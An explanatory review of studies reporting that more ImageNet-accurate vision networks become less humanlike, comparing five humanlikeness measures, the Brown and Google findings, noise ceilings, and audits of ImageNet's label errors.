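# Is the falling humanlikeness of accurate vision models an artifact of ImageNet?

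## How are accuracy and humanlikeness compared, and where does ImageNet enter?

An image classifier is a program that names something in a picture. Since 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of simple units and learn the connections between those units from labelled examples. Engineers want these networks to be accurate, and vision scientists also use them as models of how people and monkeys see. For some years, more accurate networks also seemed to be better models. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) traces this idea to work from 2013 and 2014 in which Yamins and colleagues found that units in object-recognition networks responded to pictures much as neurons in the monkey brain do. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses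 better.

Several later studies report that the relationship reversed past some level of accuracy, with more accurate models becoming less humanlike. Most of these studies measured accuracy only on ImageNet, so the finding has two possible explanations. Vision models may really become less humanlike as they become more capable, or a very high ImageNet score may require something that neither people nor good vision systems need.

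### The plot

Most of the evidence comes from scatter plots in which each dot is a model. The horizontal axis shows capability, meaning how well the model scores on a vision test, and the vertical axis shows humanlikeness, meaning how closely the model matches human or monkey vision on some stated test. Researchers make these plots by running finished models through both tests. Linsley and colleagues did this with hundreds of models from TIMM, a public library that holds about a decade of network designs. If humanlikeness rises with capability and then falls, the plot shows a decline. If it rises and then levels off, the plot shows a plateau, which is a weaker finding and may need a different explanation.

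The changepoint is the accuracy at which the fitted trend turns from rising to falling, and its position depends on how researchers fit the trend. Linsley and colleagues fitted their lines to the models on the Pareto frontier, which no other model beats on both scores. Their lines therefore describe the most brainlike models at each accuracy, not the average ones.

Ready-made models also differ in many ways at once. A 2023 network that outscores one from 2015 usually has a different size, design, training set and training recipe, so the plot cannot show which of these lowered its humanlikeness. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, partly avoided this problem by training 722 networks themselves, with sweeps that changed one setting at a time, such as depth or length of training.

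### The ImageNet benchmark

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the web, sorted into classes. The standard version has 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million pictures for training and 50,000 more for testing, called the validation set, according to *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026), a paper on a new network design. Each picture has one official label, which came from the web search that found the picture and which crowd workers then checked. Some classes are everyday objects and others are very narrow, including 24 breeds of terrier (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020).

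ImageNet accuracy, or top-1 accuracy, is the share of validation pictures for which a model's first guess among the 1,000 classes matches the official label. Random guessing would give 0.1%. Since many pictures contain objects from more than one class, some researchers prefer multi-label accuracy, which counts a guess as correct if it matches any label reviewers accepted.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. The best score depends on what training is allowed. A network trained only on ImageNet reaches 86.0% in *ViT-5* (2026). Networks that are pretrained on much larger collections and then trained further on ImageNet, or fine-tuned, do better. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reached 91.0%, and the 92.4% in *OmniVec* (2023) appears to remain the highest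 score for fine-tuned networks. If researchers leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a final linear layer on top of it, the record is 89.3%, from *Xray-Visual Models* (2026).

*StableTTA* (2026) lists higher scores, near 96%, for a method that adapts models during testing. The same method raises the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, from 56.5% to 89.3%. These scores are not comparable with scores from models tested without adaptation.

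A high score is also a poor guide to which system is more capable overall. Using the official labels, Volkov and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.5% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2026 that handles text and images, and 91.3% for EVA-02, a specialised image network from 2023. As a classifier, EVA-02 can only choose among the 1,000 classes, whereas GPT-5.4 can answer open questions about a picture.

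### Five tests of humanlikeness

Humanlikeness, the plot's vertical axis, is harder to define because researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree. Most of the evidence comes from five tests.

For the Perceptual Score, people see a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and judge which copy is closer to the original. The model's choice is the copy that produces internal activity closer to that produced by the original, with the distance summed over several layers. If a share *p* of the raters chose one copy, the model gets *p* for choosing that copy and 1 − *p* for choosing the other. The score is 100 times the average. Kumar and colleagues report 64.3 for an untrained network and 68.9 for AlexNet.

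Feature-importance alignment measures how closely models and humans agree on which parts of a picture matter for recognition. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) took human importance maps from ClickMe, a game in which a player uncovers the important parts of a picture until a neural network can name it. They made each model's map by computing how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the model's decision. The score is the rank correlation between the human and model maps, averaged over pictures.

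Neural predictivity compares a model with a brain. Experimenters show pictures to monkeys while recording from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that handles object recognition. They fit a linear mapping from activity in one layer of the model to the neurons' responses, then check how well it predicts responses to pictures they left out of the fit. The model's score comes from its best-fitting layer. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) investigated whether newer networks were becoming more or less brainlike. Brain-Score has since become a public leaderboard.

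Odd-one-out accuracy depends more on meaning than on appearance. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million human judgments on pictures from THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of object. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and picked the one least like the other two. The model's choice is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar internal representations. The score is the share of trials on which the model's choice matches the person's.

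Error consistency looks at mistakes. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most pictures by luck, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, subtract the agreement that luck would produce. Let *c*<sub>obs</sub> be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, independent errors would give

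*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>),

and error consistency is

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of the pictures right. They would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. The test needs pictures hard enough to cause errors, such as silhouettes and line drawings. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended it to 17 sets of unusual pictures in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021).

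### The noise ceiling

No model can get a perfect score on most of these tests, because people disagree with one another and a neuron's response to the same picture varies. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach given this variation. For the odd-one-out task, the ceiling is 67.22%, based on 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. Some triplets, such as knife, table and candelabra, have no clear answer. Guessing gives 33.3%, so a model that scores 60% is nearly four fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

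To handle this problem, Fel and colleagues split the players at random into two halves and correlated the halves' maps. The average correlation was 0.66, and they divided every model's score by it. The human upper bound on the Perceptual Score is 73.9, less than ten points above an untrained network's score. A gap of 1.5 points, which would hardly matter in ImageNet accuracy, is about a sixth of that range.

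A fixed ceiling can flatten a trend as models approach it, but it cannot turn a rise into a fall. The best standard model that Fel and colleagues tested reached 38% of human agreement, far below the ceiling. The maximum for error consistency (κ), however, changes with accuracy. If a person gets 75% of the test pictures right and a model gets 95%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least a fifth of the pictures, so κ cannot exceed about 0.27 however similar their vision is. A model's error consistency can therefore fall simply because the model outperforms people on the test.

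### ImageNet's three roles

ImageNet plays three roles in the comparison. Accuracy on ImageNet is the horizontal axis of the plot. Most of the models were also trained only on ImageNet or fine-tuned on it. For some tests, researchers also use ImageNet pictures to measure humanlikeness.

The effect of a flaw in ImageNet depends on the role ImageNet plays. Wrong labels in the validation set change a model's measured accuracy but not its humanlikeness score. Wrong labels in the training set can change the model itself, and so can affect both. Odd test pictures can lower the humanlikeness score of a model that would look quite humanlike on other pictures. All five studies below measure accuracy on ImageNet, but they vary in how they use it for training and for testing humanlikeness.

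| Test | Study | Training of the models | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Score | Kumar and colleagues | ImageNet, at low resolution | Patches from a separate photo collection |
| Feature-importance alignment | Fel and colleagues | ImageNet, some with extra data | ImageNet validation pictures |
| Neural predictivity | Linsley and colleagues | Varied, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | Pictures from experiments on monkeys |
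| Odd-one-out accuracy | Muttenthaler and colleagues | ImageNet, larger datasets, or pictures with text | THINGS |
| Error consistency | Geirhos and colleagues | ImageNet | Silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with swapped textures, plus ordinary ImageNet pictures |

Feature-importance alignment thus uses ImageNet in every role, but ImageNet test pictures cannot explain any fall in the Perceptual Score. Muttenthaler and colleagues come closest to separating accuracy from the training data. For models never trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the model's final features and used that classifier's accuracy. ImageNet's class list can matter even where its pictures do not. Geirhos and colleagues compared models with people who chose from 16 everyday categories, so they averaged each model's probabilities over all the ImageNet classes in each category, with every breed counting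 towards "dog".

### What each explanation predicts

Wrong labels are the simplest explanation. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the official validation labels incorrect, so a classifier that always named something in the picture could match only about 88% of them. Scoring higher requires matching some of the wrong labels, and a model might do that by learning patterns in the dataset that people do not follow. If this is the cause, rescoring the same models with better labels should remove the decline. The new labels would have to change the models' accuracy ranking, because merely stretching or squeezing the accuracy axis would leave the decline in place.

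Correcting the labels can change how models compare on accuracy. On the corrected labels of Volkov and colleagues, the largest SigLIP 2 model they tested, which learned from pictures paired with text, rises from 86.7% to 89.0% accuracy. It overtakes EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, which rises from 87.1% to 88.2%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 625 of the classes were relabelled, the gap between EVA-02 and OpenAI's GPT-4o shrank from about 14 points to under 8. However, rescoring cannot settle whether wrong labels in the training set made the models less humanlike, because testing that requires retraining them.

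Fine-grained classes could make humanlikeness decline even with perfect labels. A network that separates two dozen breeds of terrier must rely on details most people never learn, and each further gain in accuracy may pull it away from ordinary human vision. If so, the decline should disappear when researchers remove the narrow classes or merge them into everyday ones. They can merge classes at scoring, which changes only the measured accuracy, or before training, which also changes the models.

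A third explanation is spurious cues, features that predict the label in a dataset without being part of the object, such as a background or a watermark. Tsipras and colleagues cite the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. People see the military uniform as the main object in many pictures of that class, but models still predict "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms are so common in pictures with that label. If such cues drive the decline, the most accurate models should lose their lead on pictures without the cues, and humanlikeness should not fall as accuracy on those pictures rises.

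The broadest explanation is that the decline comes from ImageNet as a whole, with its particular mix of classes, photographs and labels. In that case, the decline in humanlikeness should disappear when researchers train and score models on other datasets, or measure capability with a wider range of visual tasks. If more capable models really do become less like human vision, the decline should persist whether researchers replace ImageNet for training, for scoring or for measuring capability.

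The decline could also be an artifact of something other than ImageNet. Scores on one test of humanlikeness may fall while scores on others keep rising, or a few unusual models at the top of the accuracy range may skew the trend. In either case, the decline could persist across every change of dataset and still be weak evidence about capable vision models in general.

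## Which studies found that more accurate models are less humanlike?

Four studies from 2022 to 2025 report that more accurate vision models are less humanlike. Kumar and colleagues at Google found this in judgments of visual similarity. In the other three studies, researchers in Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University found it in the parts of a picture that models rely on and in how well models predict the responses of monkey neurons. Some years earlier, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had noticed that accuracy and brainlikeness were only weakly linked among the best classifiers.

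### The early rise in Brain-Score

The first version of Brain-Score, which Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, averaged three scores for each network. Two were neural predictivity scores, one for inferotemporal cortex and one for V4, an earlier area of the monkey's visual system. The third compared the network's behaviour with people's.

The neural data came from two macaques that looked at 2,560 greyscale pictures. Each picture showed a computer model of an object, such as a car or a chair, pasted onto a natural background. The experimenters recorded from 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in inferotemporal cortex, and showed each picture about 50 times to average out variation in the responses. For the behavioural score, 1,472 people saw similar pictures for a tenth of a second each and then chose which of two objects they had seen. A network scored well if its pattern of successes and failures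 across pictures matched the people's.

Over the full range of accuracy, the average score correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy (0.92). Much of that range consisted of small networks that the researchers had put together at random. Among the well-known networks with at least 70% accuracy, the correlation was not statistically significant, and the scores all lay between roughly 0.52 and 0.56. The three top scorers (DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101) were not the most accurate networks. PNASNet, the most accurate at 82.9%, predicted human behaviour considerably worse than the older ResNet-101, although behavioural scores still generally rose with accuracy.

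These results show a plateau. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2020) then proposed a shared platform to which laboratories could contribute experiments and models. Later authors disagree about what this work found. Kumar and colleagues describe a positive correlation that weakens at high accuracy, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes a positive trend that levels off. Fel and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for a stronger claim, that recent large networks explain neural data worse than older, less accurate ones. The 2018 results support only the first two descriptions.

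### Judgments of visual similarity

Kumar and colleagues have the best-controlled evidence of a decline, because they trained all 722 of their networks themselves. Some were ResNets or EfficientNets, two families of convolutional network, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Others were vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and learn how to combine information from them. They trained them all on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, about a twelfth of the usual area.

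The researchers chose that size to match the patches human raters had judged. Some patches contained noise, blur or compression errors, and others came from software for tasks such as colourising or sharpening pictures. The raters were therefore comparing fine visual detail, and it hardly mattered what object a patch showed.

The Perceptual Score starts from a distance between two patches. At each position (*h*, *w*) in layer *l*, a network's activity is a list of numbers, which the researchers rescale so that only its pattern counts. If *a* is the list for the original patch and *b* the list for a distorted copy, the distance is

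*d* = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (1 / *H*<sub>*l*</sub>*W*<sub>*l*</sub>) Σ<sub>*h*,*w*</sub> ‖*a*<sub>*l*,*h*,*w*</sub> − *b*<sub>*l*,*h*,*w*</sub>‖²,

where *H*<sub>*l*</sub> and *W*<sub>*l*</sub> are the layer's height and width. The inner sum is thus an average over positions, and the outer sum adds up the layers. The network's choice is the copy at the smaller distance. If four out of five raters made the same choice, the network earns 0.8, and if only one did, it earns 0.2. Guessing would give a Perceptual Score of about 50.

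With standard training settings, the more accurate networks consistently got lower Perceptual Scores. ResNet-18 had the highest score, 68.5, with an accuracy of 52.0%. EfficientNet-B5 had the lowest, 67.2, with an accuracy of 66.3%. All of these networks scored below AlexNet's 68.9.

Kumar and colleagues then built shallower ResNets to see how far the pattern went. The Perceptual Score rose as they removed layers, peaked at 69.1 with six layers left, and fell when they removed more. The plot of score against accuracy is therefore an inverted U. At accuracies above the peak, the correlation between accuracy and Perceptual Score was −0.84. A ResNet with 200 layers and one with three had similar scores, although their accuracies differed by 45 percentage points.

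Networks of different depths differ in more than accuracy, so stronger evidence comes from experiments that kept the design and training pictures the same and varied only the amount of training. ResNets reached their best Perceptual Score when their accuracy was only 15–25%, and the deeper ones got there within the first few passes through the training set. Vision transformers peaked after about 60 passes, at an accuracy of 40–50%. After these peaks, more training raised accuracy and lowered the Perceptual Score. The training schedule for ResNets makes accuracy jump at certain points, and their Perceptual Score dropped in steps at the same points.

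Other settings gave similar results. Weight decay, a penalty that discourages strong connections in a network, is normally set to the value that gives the best accuracy. In most of the networks, that value gave the worst Perceptual Score, and both higher and lower values improved it. Making networks narrower usually improved the score too. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was an exception, because more of it lowered both accuracy and Perceptual Score. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less absolute, was another exception. It lowered the Perceptual Scores of the deeper ResNets and barely changed any network's accuracy.

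Kumar and colleagues looked for a cause but did not find one. Scores do not seem to fall because good classifiers learn to ignore distortions such as blur, which don't change what an object is. As a ResNet's training went on and its score fell, the difference between its distances to the nearer and farther patches stayed about the same. The inverted U also held under two other ways of computing distance, and deeper networks still did worse when the researchers used only the best layer of each. Fitting the layers' weights to human judgments narrowed the gap between the six-layer and 200-layer ResNets from 1.5 points to 0.8, and training on fewer classes also narrowed it, but neither closed it.

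The low resolution does not seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained networks on pictures at least 224 pixels wide and enlarged the patches to fit, the scores were lower overall, between 64.2 and 67.6, but still followed the same inverted U.

The study's main weakness is that the differences are small. In all the experiments with the standard distance, scores ranged from 65.0 to 69.7, while the human upper bound is 73.9. The fall from ResNet-18 to EfficientNet-B5 was 1.3 points. This fall is probably not due to chance, because the researchers trained each standard network five times and averaged the results. But EfficientNet-B5 still matched people better than an untrained network did (64.3).

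The Perceptual Score of ResNets also peaks surprisingly early, at 20% accuracy, when they still get four out of five pictures wrong. This makes it hard to explain the decline by networks becoming better than people at ImageNet or running out of correct labels to match.

### The parts of a picture that matter

Fel and colleagues tested whether networks and people use the same parts of a picture to recognize objects. They compared the ClickMe maps with those of 84 ready-made networks, 50 of which were convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. DenseNet121 matched people best, with 38% of the agreement found between people. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to match people less well. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, reached 22%, the same as BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%.

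This is a much bigger fall than the one in the Perceptual Score, but a simple control makes the scores harder to interpret. Objects in ImageNet tend to be near the middle of the picture, and so do the areas that people mark. Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and tested how well it matched the map for each picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this average map, which is the same for every picture. Some of the differences between networks may therefore come from how strongly their maps favour the centre, and have little to do with which features they use.

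Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of human data. One covers 200 pictures and came from Clicktionary, a game much like ClickMe except that a second person, rather than a neural network, guesses the object. For the other, 199 people saw pictures with only part of the object visible and had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. They measured how quickly the accuracy of both people and networks improved as more of the important pixels appeared. More accurate networks matched people less well on both tests.

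However, the three tests differed on which networks were humanlike. BagNet33 was the best match to people in the animal test but scored only 22% on ClickMe. Among networks not specially trained to match people, scores on ClickMe and Clicktionary had a correlation of 0.77. The correlation with the animal test was 0.51 for ClickMe and 0.21 for Clicktionary, and the latter was not statistically significant. The decline appeared on all three tests even though they are only loosely related, which is evidence that it is real. But all three used ImageNet pictures, so a peculiarity of those pictures could have affected all of them.

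At a lecture by Serre, *Vision beyond ImageNet* (2025), an audience member pointed out that the networks' maps might be getting worse at showing what a network uses, even if the network is not becoming less humanlike. Serre replied that other ways of making the maps gave very similar results. Fel and colleagues had also found the same decline after shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so noise in individual pixels doesn't fully explain the decline.

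One of their results does suggest that the choice of method affects the scores. Maps made from an ordinary vision transformer's attention weights, which control how it combines image patches, had a correlation of 0.39 with the human maps. With the standard method, the transformer's correlation was 0.29, even after the correction for disagreement between people. If the standard method underrates transformers more than other networks, it could exaggerate the decline, because many of the most accurate recent networks are transformers. That would not explain the low score of the ConvNeXt, which is convolutional.

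### Recordings from monkeys

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) first analyzed the public Brain-Score data, which by then included three sets of recordings from inferotemporal cortex. They compared the ImageNet accuracy of 104 networks with how well each network predicted the neurons' responses. Schrimpf and colleagues had found no clear trend among accurate networks in 2018. With newer networks included, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose in all three sets.

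They then tested 135 networks on a different kind of recording, from Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard. The laboratory had recorded from 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in another while the animals looked at natural photographs. The experimenters showed each photograph in shifted positions, 256 for the first monkey and 49 for the second, so that the neurons responded to one part of it after another. This let them map which parts of the photograph made the neurons fire.

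To score a network, Linsley and colleagues divided its activity into patches that corresponded to these positions. They fitted the linear mapping to some of the photographs and tested it on one they had left out.

The more accurate networks again predicted the neurons' responses less well, in both monkeys and in both of the brain areas recorded. This held for transformers and for networks that had trained on extra data, learned without labels or been made robust to pictures designed to fool them. For example, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. That example alone would fit a plateau just as well, but the Pareto frontier shows a decline. The researchers do not say at what accuracy the decline begins.

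Unfamiliar pictures cannot be the whole explanation for the decline in the Brain-Score results, because the decline also appeared with the new photographs, which are much closer to ImageNet. Brain-Score's greyscale objects pasted onto backgrounds look nothing like ImageNet, and accurate networks may cope badly with them for that reason. Linsley and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell each set of test pictures from ImageNet, based on a network's internal activity. It succeeded 98.7% of the time with one of the standard Brain-Score sets, but only 56.5% of the time with the new photographs, which is close to guessing.

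The evidence from the new recordings is still limited because each monkey saw only 14 photographs. The shifted positions provide many more data points, but these are far from independent because patches of the same photograph share objects, lighting and background. A few unusual photographs could have strongly affected the networks' ranking.

The choice of neurons is another limitation. The electrodes were in regions that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no class for faces or people, so a network might get better at ImageNet without getting better at what these neurons do. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the neurons also responded to other things and that many ImageNet pictures contain faces. Their best reply is that the three Brain-Score sets gave the same result with neurons that responded to objects more generally.

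### The 2025 curves

In April 2025 Linsley and colleagues posted an update that covered many newer networks, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it the same year. It contains three plots of humanlikeness against accuracy. The two findings people are most likely to remember come from different plots with different recordings: a reversal near 70%, and a very accurate network that is no more brainlike than an old one.

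The 70% figure comes from Brain-Score and the same recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used in 2018. Linsley and colleagues found that networks improved as models of inferotemporal cortex up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that level, scores fell as accuracy rose.

The network at the peak of the curve, VOneGRCNN-52e-full, came out of a Brain-Score workshop, and its designers were trying to improve neural predictivity. Most of the networks to its right were presumably built for accuracy, so the peak partly reflects a difference in design goals. Brain-Score also lets people submit models under pseudonyms, so it is not always clear how a network was trained.

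For the second plot, the researchers used about 350 networks from the TIMM library, whose origins are better documented. They measured accuracy with multiple labels per picture, which let them compare the networks with five people who had spent months on the same task. Of the networks, 111 scored within the human range and four scored above it, all from the EVA family. Beyond around the accuracy of TResNet, a ResNet variant designed to run fast on graphics processors, more accurate networks tended to predict neural responses less well. EVA-02, from 2023, predicted them only about as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019. The researchers report similar reversals when they measured accuracy with the original ImageNet labels or on harder pictures.

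The preprint is inconsistent about which recordings this second plot uses. Linsley and colleagues cite the older Brain-Score recordings in one sentence, but refer to the Harvard recordings when they introduce the experiment and again in the caption. The description of monkeys looking at different parts of natural photographs fits only the Harvard data. Serre also said in the 2025 lecture that the trend appeared both in Brain-Score and in the recordings from Livingstone's group. The comparison of EVA-02 with MobileNetV3 therefore almost certainly uses the small set of photographs from the 2023 study and has the same weaknesses.

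Linsley and colleagues also tried to find out why some networks modelled these neurons better than others. They split the networks by accuracy into two groups, with TResNet as the dividing point. In the less accurate group, neural predictivity rose with ImageNet accuracy and training set size. In the more accurate group, nothing about a network's design or training explained its neural predictivity, including its size, depth, architecture and training data.

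This fits a plateau at least as well as a decline. If higher accuracy reliably made networks less brainlike, at least some of the methods that raise accuracy, such as larger networks and more data, should be associated with lower scores. The lines in the plot follow the best-scoring networks, and the top scores can fall while the average stays about the same. Linsley and colleagues say in their summary that alignment is levelling off and, in some cases, getting worse.

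The third plot repeats the ClickMe comparison with the larger collection of networks. A ResNet trained to resist misleading pictures matched people best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks matched them much less closely. The best network in the 2022 study captured only 38%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 study smoothed the networks' maps.

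### How much independent evidence there is

The evidence is less varied than the number of papers suggests. Linsley and Serre co-wrote all three papers from Brown, and the 2025 paper mostly adds networks to comparisons from the earlier two. It reuses the ClickMe maps and both kinds of monkey recordings. That leaves four main sources of data on human or monkey vision: the patch judgments, the experiments with ImageNet pictures, the Brain-Score recordings and the Harvard recordings. Four papers report a decline, and Linsley or Serre co-wrote all of them except the one by Kumar and colleagues, which uses the patch judgments. The MIT group that created Brain-Score found a plateau, although with older networks.

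The studies also put the start of the decline at very different accuracies. Some of the difference is due to picture size, since networks score lower on ImageNet when the pictures are only 64 pixels wide. But picture size can hardly explain why ResNets had their best Perceptual Scores after a few passes through the training set, when they still got most pictures wrong. Kumar and colleagues may have found a different effect from the one in the monkey recordings. Judging distorted patches depends on fine detail, and a network could get worse at judging them early in training while still becoming a better model of how monkeys recognise objects.

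The table lists the comparisons separately, because the 2023 and 2025 papers each contain more than one.

| Study | Measure of humanlikeness | Models | Accuracy at which the decline begins | ImageNet's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018 | Brain-Score (two brain areas and behaviour) | Dozens | No decline; the rise fades at about 70% | Accuracy and most training |
| Kumar and colleagues | Perceptual Score | 722 | 15–25% for ResNets and 40–50% for vision transformers, varying training length on small pictures | Accuracy and training |
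| Fel and colleagues | Feature-importance alignment | 84 | Past DenseNet121; no percentage given | Accuracy, training and test pictures |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | Neural predictivity, Brain-Score recordings | 104 | Not given | Accuracy and most training |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | Neural predictivity, Harvard recordings | 135 | Not given | Accuracy and training; test pictures resemble ImageNet |
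| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Neural predictivity, Brain-Score recordings | Not given | About 70% | Accuracy and most training |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Neural predictivity, Harvard recordings | About 350 | Past TResNet, using multi-label accuracy | Accuracy and training; test pictures resemble ImageNet |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Feature-importance alignment | Hundreds | Past a ResNet trained to resist misleading pictures | Accuracy, training and test pictures |

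## Do ImageNet's label errors and annotation habits explain the decline?

Many of ImageNet's labels are wrong or incomplete, and the most accurate classifiers reproduce some of the mistakes. But wrong test labels can only reorder models whose accuracies are already close, and the decline in neural predictivity persists when researchers score the models with better labels. Errors in the test labels therefore explain very little of the decline, though errors in the training labels are harder to rule out.

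### How the pictures got their labels

ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They entered each class's names into several search engines, both alone and with the name of the broader class added (e.g. "whippet" and "whippet dog"), and repeated some searches in other languages. They labeled each picture with the class whose search had returned it.

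Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then checked the results. As Tsipras and colleagues describe, the workers saw a description of one class and a grid of pictures, and selected every picture that contained an object of that class. They were told to ignore anything else in the picture. If a large enough majority selected a picture, it entered the dataset. Nobody asked the workers what a picture showed, and they did not know the other 999 classes.

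A worker who sees a school bus under the heading "passenger car" may well accept it, not knowing that "school bus" is also a class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that mistake in the dataset, along with a feather boa labelled "quill" and pairs of classes that nobody could tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When a picture contains several objects, its label depends on which search found it. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a picture of a groom and a woman in a gown in front of a fence, officially labelled "picket fence".

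Some labeling errors affect whole classes. The black-footed ferret is an endangered wild species, but Kisel and colleagues report that almost all the pictures in that class show domestic ferrets. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

### Errors that a model can learn

Wrong labels can distort a comparison between models only if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a worker accidentally labels a picture of a teapot "violin". Nothing in the picture predicts this, so a model can match the label only by luck, about one time in a thousand. Random errors like this lower every model's accuracy by about the same proportion and leave the order of the models unchanged.

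The ferret errors are different because the same search mislabelled both the test and training pictures. A network trained on ImageNet therefore learns to label domestic ferrets as black-footed ferrets and is scored as correct, while a person who knew the animals would be scored as wrong on the same pictures.

Beyer and colleagues measured how much networks gain from such habits when a picture has several correct labels. They calculated how often a random choice among each picture's correct labels would match the official one. For "desktop computer", whose pictures usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, a random choice would match 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, then one of the most accurate networks, matched 71.1% of the time. The best networks also beat random choice overall across 253 ambiguous classes.

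Older networks had learned some of these habits too. VGG16, from 2014, scored 60.0% on desktop computers, twice the guesser's score. But on "muzzle" it scored 55.0%, below the guesser's 73.8%, while Noisy Student scored 100%.

A network could also beat random guessing among a picture's objects without exploiting ImageNet's labeling habits, by naming the most prominent object when the official label does too. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to choose the main object in 2,156 pictures that contained several. In 650 of them, most people chose something other than the official label. Networks still matched the official label on those pictures much more often than random guessing would, so they must have been using something other than what people found prominent.

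### How many labels are wrong

Audits of ImageNet's test labels report different error rates, mostly because they used different methods to find errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, which people then checked. It estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten datasets, and about 6% for ImageNet.

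Beyer and colleagues also used six networks to collect candidate labels for each of the 50,000 validation pictures. If all six networks' labels matched the official one, the team kept it without further checks. For the other 24,889 pictures, five raters judged up to eight candidate labels at a time. The raters accepted none of the labels for 3,163 pictures, or 6% of the validation set. The resulting labels are called ReaL, for "reassessed labels".

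This method saves a lot of work, but it misses any wrong label that all six networks had learned to reproduce. Those errors are the most likely to inflate accurate models' scores. Shankar and colleagues avoided the problem by reviewing every distinct prediction that 72 networks made on 20,000 of the validation pictures, whether or not it matched the official label. Three people spent three months reviewing these and a similar number of newer pictures. They found that 18.2% of the validation pictures had more than one correct label, with an average of 2.3 labels each.

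In the newest and most thorough full audit, seven trained annotators working with Volkov and colleagues studied the pictures in each class, then drew boxes around the objects a person would notice on first viewing. By their count, a third of the pictures have several valid labels, and 12% of the official labels are wrong. That 12% includes the labels of the 3.8% of validation pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

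| Audit | Pictures | How reviewers found labels | Official label wrong | Several valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2020 | 10,000 | Crowd workers chose among labels that ten models proposed | – | More than 20% |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | 50,000, about half of them checked by people | Crowd workers judged labels that six models proposed | 6% (no label accepted) | 14.9% |
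| Shankar and colleagues, 2020 | 20,000 | Three trained reviewers judged the predictions of 72 models | – | 18.2% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | 50,000, with people checking the suspicious ones | An algorithm flagged labels and crowd workers checked them | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | 50,000 | Seven trained annotators boxed the noticeable objects | 12% | 33.3% |

Even careful corrections contain mistakes. Kisel and colleagues rechecked some of their corrections that GPT-4o disagreed with and rejected about half of those that gave a picture a single new label. The group has since been checking its labels a second time, so the 12% may still change a little.

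Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the mistakes of a very accurate model. Their network, a vision transformer with three billion parameters, scored 89.5% on the official labels and 96.3% on the labels from Shankar and colleagues, which left 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers went through all of them, sometimes using image searches. In one case they identified a city from a bridge in the background and then confirmed that a yellow car was one of that city's taxis.

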